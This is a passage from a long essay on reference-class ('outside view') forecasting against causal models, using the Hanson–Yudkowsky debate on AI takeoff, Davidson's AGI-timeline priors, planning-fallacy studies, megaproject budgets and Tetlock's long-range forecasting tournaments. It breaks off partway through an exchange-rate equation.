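A forecast that something will "eventually" happen can never turn out to be wrong, so it can't build up a record of success or failure, and a planner choosing what to do in the next ten years learns little from it. The prediction about chips is more useful. It says that if AI systems take over the research, progress in computing should run ahead of its old trend, which is the kind of conditional prediction Popper thought science could make. It has no date either, but people can check it once the condition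 holds. Yudkowsky's and Hanson's predictions from 2008 have to be judged against the record of AI progress since then.

### How similar past cases have to be

Yudkowsky accepts that the outside view works well in many cases, and he tries to say which ones. A student might plan to finish each of three assignments nine or ten days early, finish them only one or two days early, and then plan to finish the next one eight days early. We should predict that the student will finish about one day early, and ignore any explanation of why this time will be different. We don't need to know what delays the student, because the cause is probably the same each time.

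He compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. The comparison holds only if the new case is about as similar to the past cases as they are to one another, and the same sort of forces act in all of them. By 2013 he was saying that the outside view should work less well on a new thing that resembles the old things less than they resemble each other, especially if its causes are very different.

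The Phillips curve failed this condition. The years economists had plotted were similar, because in all of them the central bank was holding inflation down and people expected it to stay low. The years after the policy changed were outside that range. The number of past observations didn't matter, because none contained the new cause.

The condition is harder to apply to Hanson's growth modes. The jumps to animal brains, farming and industry differ so much that a jump to machine intelligence might be no more unusual than the others. If the condition is taken literally, a very mixed reference class can meet it more easily than a narrow one. But outcomes in a mixed class also vary widely, so a forecaster who uses one should give a wide range.

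Yudkowsky would say that this counts the wrong differences. Farming, science and computers all came from human brains of essentially the same size and design, and none of these inventions allowed people to build themselves better brains. A self-improving AI would differ from all of them in this respect. If he is right that this feature controls the pace of growth, farming and industry belong in the same reference class and AI does not. But this premise is a causal claim, which Hanson could reject. Forecasters therefore can't use the similarity condition to choose neutrally between a reference class and a causal model, because they need at least a rough idea of the causes before they can judge which similarities matter.

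### What can go wrong with the causal model

Hanson's main objection is to the length of the argument. In a comment on *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, he described the inside and outside views as two ends of a continuum. Forecasters near the outside end use concepts that are close to the surface of things and widely known to be useful, while those near the inside end use concepts about internal workings and longer chains of inference. Small doubts compound along such a chain. If a conclusion needs five independent steps, each 80 percent likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is only 33 percent.

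Some causal arguments rest on several separate effects rather than a chain of steps. Hanson's picture of the future centered on software copies of human brains, which an economy could multiply as fast as it could build computers. Yudkowsky thought this left out the larger effects. More computing power could also make minds faster or bigger, and better programming could improve their design. He expected all of these to matter more than extra copies, just as no number of chimpanzees can replace a human researcher. Since each would push growth upward, he concluded that Hanson's estimates were too low.

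If speed, size and design each had an independent 50 percent chance of greatly increasing growth, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.5³, or about 88 percent, which supports Yudkowsky's argument. But these chances may not be independent. If progress depended mainly on slow experiments or on the time needed to build factories, faster, bigger and better-designed minds would all meet the same obstacle, and the probability would be much closer to 50 percent. Hanson replied to a draft of the paper that leaving these factors out of a formal model didn't mean he thought them negligible, since every model has to leave out something important. Yudkowsky agreed about models in general, but thought these omissions all biased the answer in the same direction.

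As A complained, there can be many rival causal models too. Yudkowsky grants that people often find different causal models "obviously" right, just as they do with reference classes. But he thinks they can at least examine the proposed causes, ask how simple and regular each account is, and look for evidence that would distinguish between them. By contrast, he doesn't know what two people should do once they have chosen different reference classes and each insists that the other simply accept the result.

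This is an advantage when the evidence exists. Every large forecasting model of their day disagreed with Friedman and Phelps, and events in the 1970s showed that the two economists were right. With Moore's law, the useful evidence might come only after AI systems had begun to do the research, too late for anyone who needed the forecast beforehand. The famous successes are also a biased sample, because economists remember Friedman and Phelps for foreseeing the failure of the Phillips curve, but few people keep a list of the theorists who wrongly predicted the end of a trend.

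Yudkowsky concedes much of this. He says that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, and that theorists have a lot of room for error when they propose curves that nobody can observe directly. He readily admits that he lacks the data for quantitative forecasts like Hanson's. But he denies that this makes reference class forecasting a good solution, or even the best one available. He complains that it often gives more exact answers than anyone's knowledge can support, such as a doubling time of between a month and a year for the next economy. He adds that this complaint comes close to arguing "I don't know, so you can't know either!", which makes it suspect. A better reason for the complaint is that Hanson's own estimates vary widely with the formula he used.

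## Which past cases count, and what to do when they disagree

Yudkowsky's complaint that people choose different reference classes for AI is an instance of a problem philosophers have known about since the nineteenth century. The problem also affects forecasts of ordinary events.

### The reference class problem

The English logician John Venn described this problem in 1876, in a passage that the blog post *John Venn on the Reference Class Problem* (2014) reproduces. Suppose eight out of ten men aged fifty live eleven more years. If we start from that group, we can easily apply the figure to John Smith, who is fifty. But usually we start with John Smith and have to find the group ourselves. He also belongs to many other groups, such as men with his job or his state of health, and each has its own survival rate.

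In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) borrow an example in which different groups give different probabilities. A thousand people attended a rodeo, but only ten paid. Ten of the thousand were Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred was the only Canadian Scout. The chance that he didn't pay is 99 percent if we class him with the whole crowd, 10 percent if we class him with the Scouts and 33 percent if we class him with the Canadians.

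The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable figures. Here the narrowest class contains only Alfred. Neither the class of Scouts nor the class of Canadians contains the other, so the rule can't choose between them. Many philosophers have agreed with Reichenbach that we can then infer nothing, but *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* argues that we can often still draw an informative conclusion.

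The rodeo figures happen to settle whether Alfred paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so someone who paid must be both a Scout and a Canadian. Alfred is the only person who is both, so he paid. Forecasters rarely have such exact and complete counts. If 20 people had paid, the counts would no longer settle the question, and the three estimates would be 98, 10 and 33 percent.

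Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that this problem arises both for people who define probability as a frequency and for the main rival accounts, as long as those accounts put real constraints on what a person should believe. Someone who calls 10 percent a degree of belief still has to explain why it is a better one to hold than 33 percent.

Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions at once. Suppose a hospital has two models that predict which patients will need to return, and both match its records overall but disagree about hundreds of individuals. The patients they disagree about form a reference class. If one model gives them an average chance of 30 percent and the other gives 10 percent, the hospital can count how many came back and correct whichever model was wrong. Repeating this removes the large disagreements.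 It doesn't help someone who has only a single prediction to make, as forecasters of transformative change usually do.

### Four classes for advanced AI

People have put advanced AI in at least four classes, with very different results.

| Class | Other members | Forecast for AI | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs in the coming of a new world | Failed prophecies of an apocalypse | It won't happen | A LessWrong user called taw |
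| Growth eras | Farming, industry | The economy will double every few weeks or months | Hanson |
| Computing trends | Moore's law | A date when $1,000 buys a brain's worth of computing power | Kurzweil |
| Changes in how design happens | The origin of life, the start of human design | Expecting business as usual will look far too conservative | Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky offered his reference class in *Outside View as Conversation-Halter* mainly to show how easy it is to make one up. He wrote that if an AI rapidly improves itself, people will say afterward that it resembled the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up instead, they will compare it to the start of farming, and if nothing happens, to a failed prophecy. Each comparison will seem obvious only once the outcome is known.

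The success rate for the first class is the least well supported. taw gave it as 0 percent, but a record with no successes doesn't justify a probability of zero. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, gives the next case a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n failures, or about 1 percent after 100 failed prophecies. The class may also leave out successes, because we are less likely to remember a prediction of a new kind of society as a prophecy if it came true.

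### Hanson's class of unprecedented events

Some forecasters respond by denying that AI belongs to any class. In October 2005, Yudkowsky argued on a mailing list that no past situation was similar enough to support an outside view of when AI would arrive. He thought the data for an outside view should be close to independent draws from a single distribution.

Hanson answered that useful comparisons don't need such a strict condition, and that claims of uniqueness form a class too. Researchers could collect cases in which someone predicted an event and said nothing similar had ever happened. They could count how often the predicted events occurred and how long they took. With enough cases, they could also use regression to control for other features of the predictions.

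Yudkowsky replied that this class was biased because Hanson already had a good idea of what the data would show when he chose it. He asked why the class shouldn't instead be all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names end in N. No existing source lists the cases, so researchers would have to decide which ones counted. They would probably remember the successes or the failures more easily, depending on which they hoped to find. In Kahneman's curriculum story, by contrast, the class was obvious, and an expert could report what had happened to similar teams.

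A researcher could reduce this bias by fixing the rules for inclusion in advance and having someone else apply them without knowing the outcomes. People could still dispute the choice of class. Yudkowsky's standard is also hard to apply. He declined to define "obvious" because he expected people to argue that their favorite class met any definition he gave. But without a definition, anyone who dislikes a forecast can say that its class isn't obvious enough.

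### Reference class tennis

By 2010 Yudkowsky was using the term "reference class tennis" for disputes in which each side answers the other's reference class with one of its own. He was especially bothered when people used "outside view" to end a discussion, as if arguing further about the details could only make the forecast worse.

Hanson replied in the comments that many kinds of argument tend to be weak, that people often fail to notice this, and that warning them is different from trying to stop the conversation. He suggested openly comparing the concepts behind each forecast, including how ambiguous each one is and how well it has worked before. If Yudkowsky wanted to rely on "intelligence" and "self-improving", Hanson said, he should explain what those words leave out and how others had fared when using them. Yudkowsky had no objection to this version.

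The same thread shows why the comparison is difficult. Hanson and Yudkowsky were also discussing whether aliens would be dangerous, and Hanson thought the obvious outside view was the record of earlier contacts between peoples. Yudkowsky asked why he shouldn't instead extrapolate a trend from that record, with contacts becoming more peaceful as technology advanced, and predict extremely peaceful aliens. As with the commuter's mornings, the average and the trend of a single record give different forecasts. Yudkowsky suspected that in such cases people choose the class that supports a conclusion they have already reached.

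Because Hanson advises testing concepts on familiar cases first, he prefers classes that a substantial community of researchers has already found useful on related problems. This standard rules out a class that someone invents during an argument, such as predictions by people whose names end in N. It doesn't help us choose between growth eras and computing trends, since economists have long used the first kind of class and engineers the second.

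### Kokotajlo's proposal to drop the term

In a 2021 post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel Kokotajlo proposed that people stop using the term "outside view." The uses he had heard include reference classes and trends, but also averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to experts or markets, distrusting claims that sound weird, and starting from a prior probability that may be pure intuition. His rough impression was that only about 20 percent of uses involved a reference class.

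A second list covers what people call the inside view. One item on both lists is a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that uses comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computing power transformative AI will need. Kokotajlo explains that it looks like an inside view compared with a simple extrapolation of world output, but like an outside view compared with deferring to the head of an AI company.

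Kokotajlo's main worry was that people would trust the other methods because reference classes have a good reputation. Suppose someone thinks their community is biased toward expecting AI soon and moves their forecast ten years later. They may call this taking the outside view, but they chose the ten years by intuition and perhaps ignored biases in the other direction. Experiments on reference classes provide no evidence that this works. Kokotajlo wanted people to name the method they were using, and at Yudkowsky's suggestion he listed "analogy" separately, for comparisons with few cases or loose similarities.

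Readers of the LessWrong copy of the Center on Long-Term Risk post objected that Kokotajlo had gone too far. One reviewer pointed out that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", which is no reason to give up the words, and would have asked people only to consider whether they could be more specific. Kokotajlo called this milder version very sensible but stood by his own. Another reader kept both "outside view" and "inside view" because they mark a real difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms.

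That difference is worth naming, but it doesn't help anyone choose among patterns. Hanson's forecast and taw's both rely on patterns, yet they disagree completely. Naming the method at least makes it clear what to ask next, which is what cases the forecaster used and why they chose those.

### Combining several classes

If no class is clearly best, a forecaster can use several. In *Model combination and adjustment*, Muehlhauser (2013) recommends weighting each by its relevance, then adjusting the result for anything important that the classes miss. To choose a restaurant in a strange city, he would combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and his own liking for Asian food. If he then ate a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour, he would revise his forecast of what he would enjoy, because he knows how the fruit works. He also suggests saying "an outside view" instead of "the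 outside view" to remind people that other classes exist.

One reader of *Model Combination and Adjustment* asked whether choosing and weighting the reference classes is itself an inside view. Another agreed, but said the same is true of choosing a single favorite class. A third suggested fixing the set of classes before formulating the question so that the forecaster can't tailor them to the answer, though choosing the set would still require judgment. A fourth wanted to give three-quarters of the weight to Hanson's growth eras and the rest to current technology trends, but didn't know how to do this in practice.

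Averaging can also be the wrong way to combine classes. Take the rodeo in which 20 of the 1,000 people paid. The average of 98, 10 and 33 percent is 47 percent. But only 2 percent of the crowd paid, so being a Scout and being a Canadian are both strong evidence that Alfred did. If the two are independent, both among those who paid and among those who didn't, we should multiply their effects on the odds that he paid:

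1/49 × 441 × 98 = 882 to 1

The odds that someone in the crowd paid are 1 to 49. The odds for Scouts are 9 to 1, or 441 times higher, and the odds for Canadians are 2 to 1, or 98 times higher. Multiplying 1/49 by 441 and by 98 gives odds of 882 to 1 that Alfred paid. The chance that he didn't is then about 0.1 percent, well below the figure for any of the three classes. Averaging the classes is reasonable when they are rival estimates of the same thing, but it can be badly wrong when they are separate pieces of evidence.

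### Davidson's semi-informative prior

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) is the most detailed attempt to forecast AI from several reference classes. Davidson imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into the field and that nobody has yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks what chance this person should give, in 2021, to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

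Davidson begins with Laplace's rule, which treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. There had been 64 failures by the end of 2020, so the chance of 16 more is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80 percent

That leaves a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036. But the same rule would have given AGI a 50 percent chance in the first year of research and a 91 percent chance within ten years, which is absurd. Davidson therefore generalizes it:

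chance of success on the next trial = v / (v/p + n)

Here p is the chance of success on the first trial, n is the number of failures so far, and v controls how slowly failures lower the estimate. Laplace's rule sets p to 1/2 and v to 1. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives an example in which p is 1/100 and there have been 100 failures, so the chance of success on the next trial is 1/200 if v is 1 and 1/110 if v is 10. Davidson mostly sets v to 1, which implies that if p is 1/300, AGI has about an even chance of arriving in the first 300 years.

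To choose p, he looks at several reference classes:

- ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build
- technologies that such fields were pursuing in 2020 and that might transform society
- past technologies that transformed work and society
- notable mathematical conjectures, and how long people took to resolve them

None of these gives an exact figure, so Davidson settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle. He also tries counting trials by effort instead of by year. In one version, each 1 percent increase in the total years of work by AI researchers is a trial. In another, each 1 percent increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system is a trial. Both were growing fast, so many more trials would fit into the 16 years.

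| What counts as a trial | Chance of AGI by 2036: low p | Middle p | High p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson combines the three versions. In his central estimate, each starts with a weight of 30 percent, and the remaining 10 percent goes to the possibility that AGI can't be built. He updates these weights on the failures to build AGI so far and arrives at an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent. The update makes little difference to this figure, since a plain weighted average of the three middle figures is also about 8 percent. For 2100, his central estimate is 20 percent.

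The classes narrow p, the most important input, only to a tenfold range, and Davidson says that other people using the method would get different results. His clearest finding is that the long record of failure is weaker evidence than it seems. If p is 1/300, 64 failed years lower the yearly chance only to 1/364. Anyone who gave AGI by 2036 less than about a 5 percent chance must have expected, before research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

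A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objected that a "first trial" for AGI makes no sense, because research doesn't come in separate attempts. Davidson answers that the trials are only a convenient way to spread probability over the total effort that AGI might require, and that a different method with similar inputs would give similar results.

More seriously, as Epoch AI points out, the method ignores evidence about how close researchers are to AGI. If there is no AGI by the end of 2026, someone who counts calendar years with p at 1/300 would have to lower the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4 percent to 2.6 percent, despite six years of enormous progress in AI. Davidson meant people to start from his figures and update on such evidence, which by now should matter much more than the figures themselves.

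### How long should a trend last?

Similar arithmetic gives a starting estimate for the survival of a trend. If a trend has lasted t years, the chance that it lasts at least s more is

t / (t + s)

The formula assumes that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life, so the share of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be any fraction from 0 to 1. The trend will last at least s more years only if that share is t/(t + s) or less, which has probability t/(t + s). Applied to the 64 years without AGI, the formula gives an 80 percent chance of at least 16 more, almost exactly the same as Laplace's rule.

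| Age of the trend | Chance of a break within 10 years | Within 25 years | Within 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 50% | 71% | 88% |
| 50 years | 17% | 33% | 60% |
| 150 years | 6% | 14% | 33% |

The steady growth of the leading economies has lasted about 150 years and would have a 14 percent chance of breaking within the next 25. A rough check is Philippon's much longer productivity series, which had three breaks between 1550 and 2019, or one every 156 years. If breaks occur at random at that rate, the chance of one within 25 years is 15 percent. The close match is partly luck, since three breaks are too few to estimate a rate well.

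The formula still has the reference class problem, because the forecaster has to decide what the trend is and when it began. The formula gives steady growth an 86 percent chance of lasting another 25 years. If we instead say that world growth has been accelerating for 12,000 years, it gives the acceleration a 99.8 percent chance of lasting that long. These probabilities can't both be right, because growth can't stay steady and accelerate at the same time.

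People also tend to notice a trend after it has lasted a while, and to pick the most impressive ones, so we don't look at trends at random moments. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* raised a related problem about the wait for AGI. If the number of people interested in the question keeps doubling until AGI arrives, about half of everyone who ever asks will do so within the last doubling. If a doubling takes ten years, a typical person asking should expect AGI within about ten years, however long the wait has already been. This argument requires people to treat themselves as random members of everyone who ever asks, which is open to dispute.

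Above all, the formula leaves out causes. For decades, computer chips got faster at completing each step of a calculation, until the trend broke in 2004. Under the formula, a trend that had lasted 30 years by 2000 would have had a 14 percent chance of breaking within the next five. Muehlhauser says that someone who understood the physics could have foreseen trouble around 2005, because engineers weren't reducing the energy used per calculation as quickly as they were raising speeds.

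A reader suspected hindsight, and a researcher working with Muehlhauser checked the record. The researcher reported in a comment on *Model Combination and Adjustment* that engineers had known well in advance about the main obstacle, electric current leaking through transistors as they shrank. Industry reports warned that chip speeds might stall between 2003 and 2005, but the researcher found nobody who had predicted that they would. The industry's published targets for chip speed remained far too optimistic until 2007. The engineers' knowledge justified a much higher probability of a break in the trend than 14 percent, though they could not tell from it whether someone would find a way around the obstacle in time.

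## What experiments and forecasting tournaments show about the outside view

Much of the outside view's good reputation comes from studies of students with deadlines, builders with budgets and experts on world politics. In most of these studies, forecasters could draw on many similar cases, and researchers could score the forecasts within a few years. Neither is true of forecasts of transformative change. Whether the evidence applies to them depends on why past cases helped in the studies and whether those reasons still hold.

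### Predicting one's own work

*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) describes the best-known tests of the planning fallacy, five studies of Canadian university students. In one, 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honors thesis predicted when they would submit it. On average they expected to need 33.9 days, but they took 55.5. They also predicted when they would submit it if "everything went as poorly as it possibly could". Even these worst-case predictions averaged only 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students met them.

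| Task | Finished tasks in the averages | Predicted days | Actual days | Done by the predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honors thesis | 33 | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| School project | 91 | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37.1% |
| Personal task, such as fixing a bicycle | 62 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 42.5% |
| School project, thinking aloud | 70 | 6.0 | 7.1 | 43.6% |
| Computer tutorial, no prompting | 41 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29.3% |

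The students who thought aloud while predicting were 84 percent sure, on average, of finishing in time, but only 44 percent did. Their focus on planning may explain the gap, since about 71 percent of what they said was about their plans for doing the work, 7 percent was about past projects, and only 3 percent was about problems that might come up.

Buehler and colleagues then tried to get students to use their past experience. They gave 123 students a one-hour computer tutorial to complete within one or two weeks. Some only predicted when they would finish. Others first recalled how long before a deadline they usually finished, which was about a day, but this made almost no difference to their predictions. The rest also had to describe how they might end up finishing this assignment at their usual time. This group's predicted and actual times both averaged 7.0 days.

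That removed the bias but did not make individual predictions more accurate. These students' predictions were off by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 days for students who had no prompting. Some had become too pessimistic, and their errors balanced those of students who were still too optimistic. Relying entirely on the past would have produced a larger bias in the other direction, because finishing at their usual time would have meant about nine days on average, and the students took less than seven.

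Outsiders were also too pessimistic. Another 123 students each learned about one of the unprompted students and predicted when that person would finish. They predicted an average of 8.5 days, but the actual average was 6.8, and their errors were no smaller than those of the people doing the work. Yudkowsky's essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends asking an experienced outsider how long similar projects took, and calls this fairly reliable for projects broadly like earlier ones. The observers in this study had no special experience, so the study doesn't fairly test that advice, but it shows that people judging someone else's task can be too pessimistic instead of too optimistic.

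The experiments also give no reason to ignore the details of a case. The thesis students predicted dates that were much too early, but those who predicted later dates generally finished later, with a correlation of 0.77. Their course coordinator could have removed the average error by adding about three weeks to every prediction. Replacing each prediction with the average completion time of 55.5 days would have discarded what the students knew about their own work.

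According to the literature review in *Backward planning*, later researchers found the same underestimation across many personal, academic and work tasks. The finding is therefore well supported for predictions people make about their own familiar work a few days or weeks ahead.

### Budgets for large projects

Flyvbjerg and others turned the outside view into a practical method for public projects. The forecaster collects finished projects of the same type, records how far each went over budget, and adds enough to the new budget to give it a chosen chance of covering the final cost. The added amount is called an uplift.

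*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 studies of the method. The average cost overruns it lists, many from research by Flyvbjerg and his collaborators, include 40 percent for rail, 73 percent for information technology, 96 percent for dams and 157 percent for the Olympic Games. Projects also run over schedule, by an average of 45 percent for dams. Across 25 types of project, the average cost overrun ranges from 1 to 238 percent. Large projects usually cost more than planned, but a forecaster needs to know a new project's type to judge whether its budget should stay about the same or more than triple.

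Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003, which allowed Park (2021) to test it on real decisions in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*. The average cost overrun was 5 percent on 39 large British transport projects approved after the change, compared with 38 percent on 50 large public projects in an earlier government review.

Some of this improvement comes from raising the budgets, not from lowering costs. Adding about 31 percent to every budget would reduce an average overrun of 38 percent to 5 percent even if every project cost as much as before. More accurate budgets are still useful to a finance ministry, which needs to know how much it is committing to spend. The comparison also has limits because the earlier review covered public procurement in general, and Park had no data on canceled projects or on cost increases before the design was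 complete.

Park therefore also looked at 68 American transport projects, whose planners had estimated costs by simulating each project's risks. American officials set budgets meant to be sufficient 70 percent of the time, but only 53 percent of projects stayed within them. British officials aimed for 50 percent and achieved 62 percent. The British surplus could easily be luck because it comes from only 39 projects, but the American shortfall is too large for luck to be a likely explanation. The two countries may differ in other ways, so this is good but not conclusive evidence that the British method made budgets more realistic.

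As with the students, correcting the average left large errors in individual cases. One British project came in 58 percent under its budget and another 176 percent over. The standard deviation of the overruns was about 40 percentage points in Britain, compared with 27 in the United States. These errors can cancel out for a government with dozens of projects, but not for someone forecasting a single event.

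The wider results are mixed but mostly favorable. In a study of 420 Turkish public buildings, reference class forecasting gave the most accurate cost forecasts before the design stage, while statistical models did better once a detailed design existed. Researchers in Iceland examined 110 transport projects and saw no urgent need for the method, because existing forecasts were already fairly accurate. In Saudi Arabia, a model built from the specific risks that project managers reported did better than reference classes. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, a study of Denmark's railway Signalling Programme, describes a case in which the method was inaccurate.

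Cantarelli and colleagues studied 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. They report that using reference classes would have prevented some bad dams, but would also have led planners to reject some dams whose benefits exceeded their costs. Overall, the portfolio's economic performance would not have improved. A forecaster who applies the same discount to every ambitious proposal avoids many failures but also misses some successes.

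Several of these studies also measured how much it matters that past projects resemble the new one. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared four reference classes for the same construction project, from construction in general to the finishing of offices. Reference class forecasting did better than the alternatives only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. A later study of 52 projects by Vanhoucke and two other colleagues found that narrower classes improved accuracy until they contained too few projects to be reliable.

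Researchers still disagree about why projects overrun. Flyvbjerg blames optimism and deliberate understatement, while his critics put more weight on complexity and honest error. A planner can correct a budget without settling this dispute, as long as the causes of past overruns persist. A builder with hundreds of finished roads for comparison can reasonably assume they will persist for the several years it takes to build another.

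### Experts against base rates

World politics is a harder test because its events differ from one another more than roads do. In the project behind his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock collected experts' probabilities for events one, three and five years ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) summarize the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Experts struggled to do better than well-informed people from other fields. They also struggled to beat simple extrapolation of base rates (how often such events had happened before) for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators.

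Tetlock denies that this result shows experts do no better than chance, an exaggeration common among commentators. The narrower result still supports the outside view. Leaders and policies change often enough to provide a usable base rate, and most experts could not improve on it much over a few years. But the result provides little evidence about longer horizons, because the main study stopped at five years.

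The Good Judgment Project, a later research program that ran forecasting tournaments, tested whether people could learn to forecast better. Its training taught people to use base rates, along with other advice about probability. Tetlock and colleagues estimated that the training improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percent, compared with 25 to 40 percent from selecting the most accurate forecasters, known as superforecasters. Since the training covered several skills, base rates probably account for only part of the gain from training. Both estimates come from short-range questions.

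### Forecasts scored after 25 years

Evidence on longer horizons is scarce, partly because few old forecasts are precise enough to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that unclear wording is often a bigger problem in long-range forecasts, which may concern future technologies or circumstances. Tetlock avoided this problem in a small set of forecasts by asking 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for probabilities of specific events within 5, 10 and 25 years. By 2022 he could score them all.

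The forecasters judged 21 possible nuclear powers in each year and, in 1997 only, 40 possible secessions or border changes. The table gives their Brier scores, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. The base-rate rule assigns every country the actual frequency for that period, which no forecaster could have known beforehand.

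| Subject and horizon | Share that happened | Base-rate rule | Always "no change" | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear powers, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| New nuclear powers, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Border changes, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Border changes, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
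| Border changes, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Accuracy fell as the forecast horizon lengthened, much faster for borders than for nuclear weapons. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists' error was half that of the base-rate rule. On borders, the forecasters' advantage over the rule shrank from about a third at 5 years to about an eighth at 25, and specialists did no better than generalists. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up to the study, reports that the nuclear specialists' lead over generalists grew with the horizon.

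A longer horizon doesn't automatically favor the outside view. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear specialists had more durable causal knowledge, since the engineering needed to build a bomb is better understood than the politics of secession. One forecaster reasoned in 1997 that many states could build the bomb but strong pressures held most of them back. The forecaster expected nationalism to outweigh sanctions in South Asia and put North Korea 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006.

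But the rule the specialists beat was crude, because it gave Sweden the same chance as Pakistan. Tetlock and colleagues think one might reproduce the specialists' forecasts by asking a few questions, such as whether a state has an active weapons program and whether it sees a threat to its existence. A forecaster could use the same questions to define a narrower reference class. The specialists' causal knowledge would then help the forecaster decide which past cases to count.

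The evidence is also limited. Only three countries became declared nuclear powers, and several of the border changes came from the same regional conflicts. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10 percent. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they describe the questions as easy and the historical period as calm.

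Even on these questions, people handled long periods poorly. If an event has a constant 10 percent chance of happening in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent. Most forecasters who gave 10 percent or more for the shortest period raised their estimates for longer periods by less than this formula implies. The same mistake would make someone underestimate the chance of a transformation over a century, even if they had judged the next few years correctly.

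A question about nuclear war came closest to the problem of forecasting an unprecedented change. In 1997, the nuclear specialists put the probability that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat at 5 percent within 10 years and 11 percent within 25, on average. The generalists put it at 13 and 18 percent. No nuclear weapon was used, so the specialists scored better. But a single outcome can't show which group's probabilities were right, and the generalists would have scored better if one had been used before 2007.

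Both groups gave almost the same answers for 50 and 100 years ahead, around 30 and 40 percent. Their different records therefore did not help with the longest forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works, has met the same difficulty in its work on threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a tournament in which specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about long-run threats from AI. Four months of discussion moved neither group much. The short-run questions can show who is more accurate over a few years, but nobody can yet score the long-run ones, so the tournament doesn't measure how quickly that accuracy declines over longer periods.

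### What carries over to transformative change

The warning about optimistic plans carries over best. The students imagined how their work would go and left out what might interrupt it, and that habit doesn't depend on the deadline being a week away. A detailed scenario for a new technology can omit obstacles in the same way. The warning applies most directly to people predicting their own work, such as a company announcing when its product will be ready. Outside observers may err in the other direction, as the students watching their classmates did, so it would be a mistake to push back every forecast of change by a standard amount.

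The studies do not justify ignoring causes. The thesis students knew a good deal about their own progress, and the nuclear specialists beat a base rate calculated with hindsight. Project planners got good results when past projects closely resembled the new one. Experiments on roads or theses cannot show whether farming resembles machine intelligence closely enough to help forecast it.

Flyvbjerg argues that the outside view has the greatest advantage for nonroutine projects, which he defines as those that the managers in a particular place or organization have never attempted. Such managers lack experience and are especially prone to optimism. His argument is persuasive for a city building its first metro, because other cities have built many, but it is less helpful when nobody anywhere has done anything similar.

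Tetlock and colleagues argue against rejecting long-range forecasting altogether. Giving no weight to past records, they say, implies complete certainty that some abrupt change has made them worthless. This is a good reason to give past growth eras and long trends some weight in a forecast, even when the coming change looks unprecedented. How much weight depends on how likely the old causes are to continue operating.

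## Simple extrapolation against detailed models in past forecasts

Researchers can compare trends with theories by using each to forecast past outcomes from earlier data alone. Philippon tested additive and exponential growth this way, and others have run such tests on exchange rates, business data and technology costs.

### Exchange rates

Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, tested three leading economic theories of what determines exchange rates. One equation covers all three:

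s = a₀ + a₁(m − m\*) + a₂(y − y\*) + a₃(r − r\*) + a₄(π − π\*) + a₅T + a₆T\* + error

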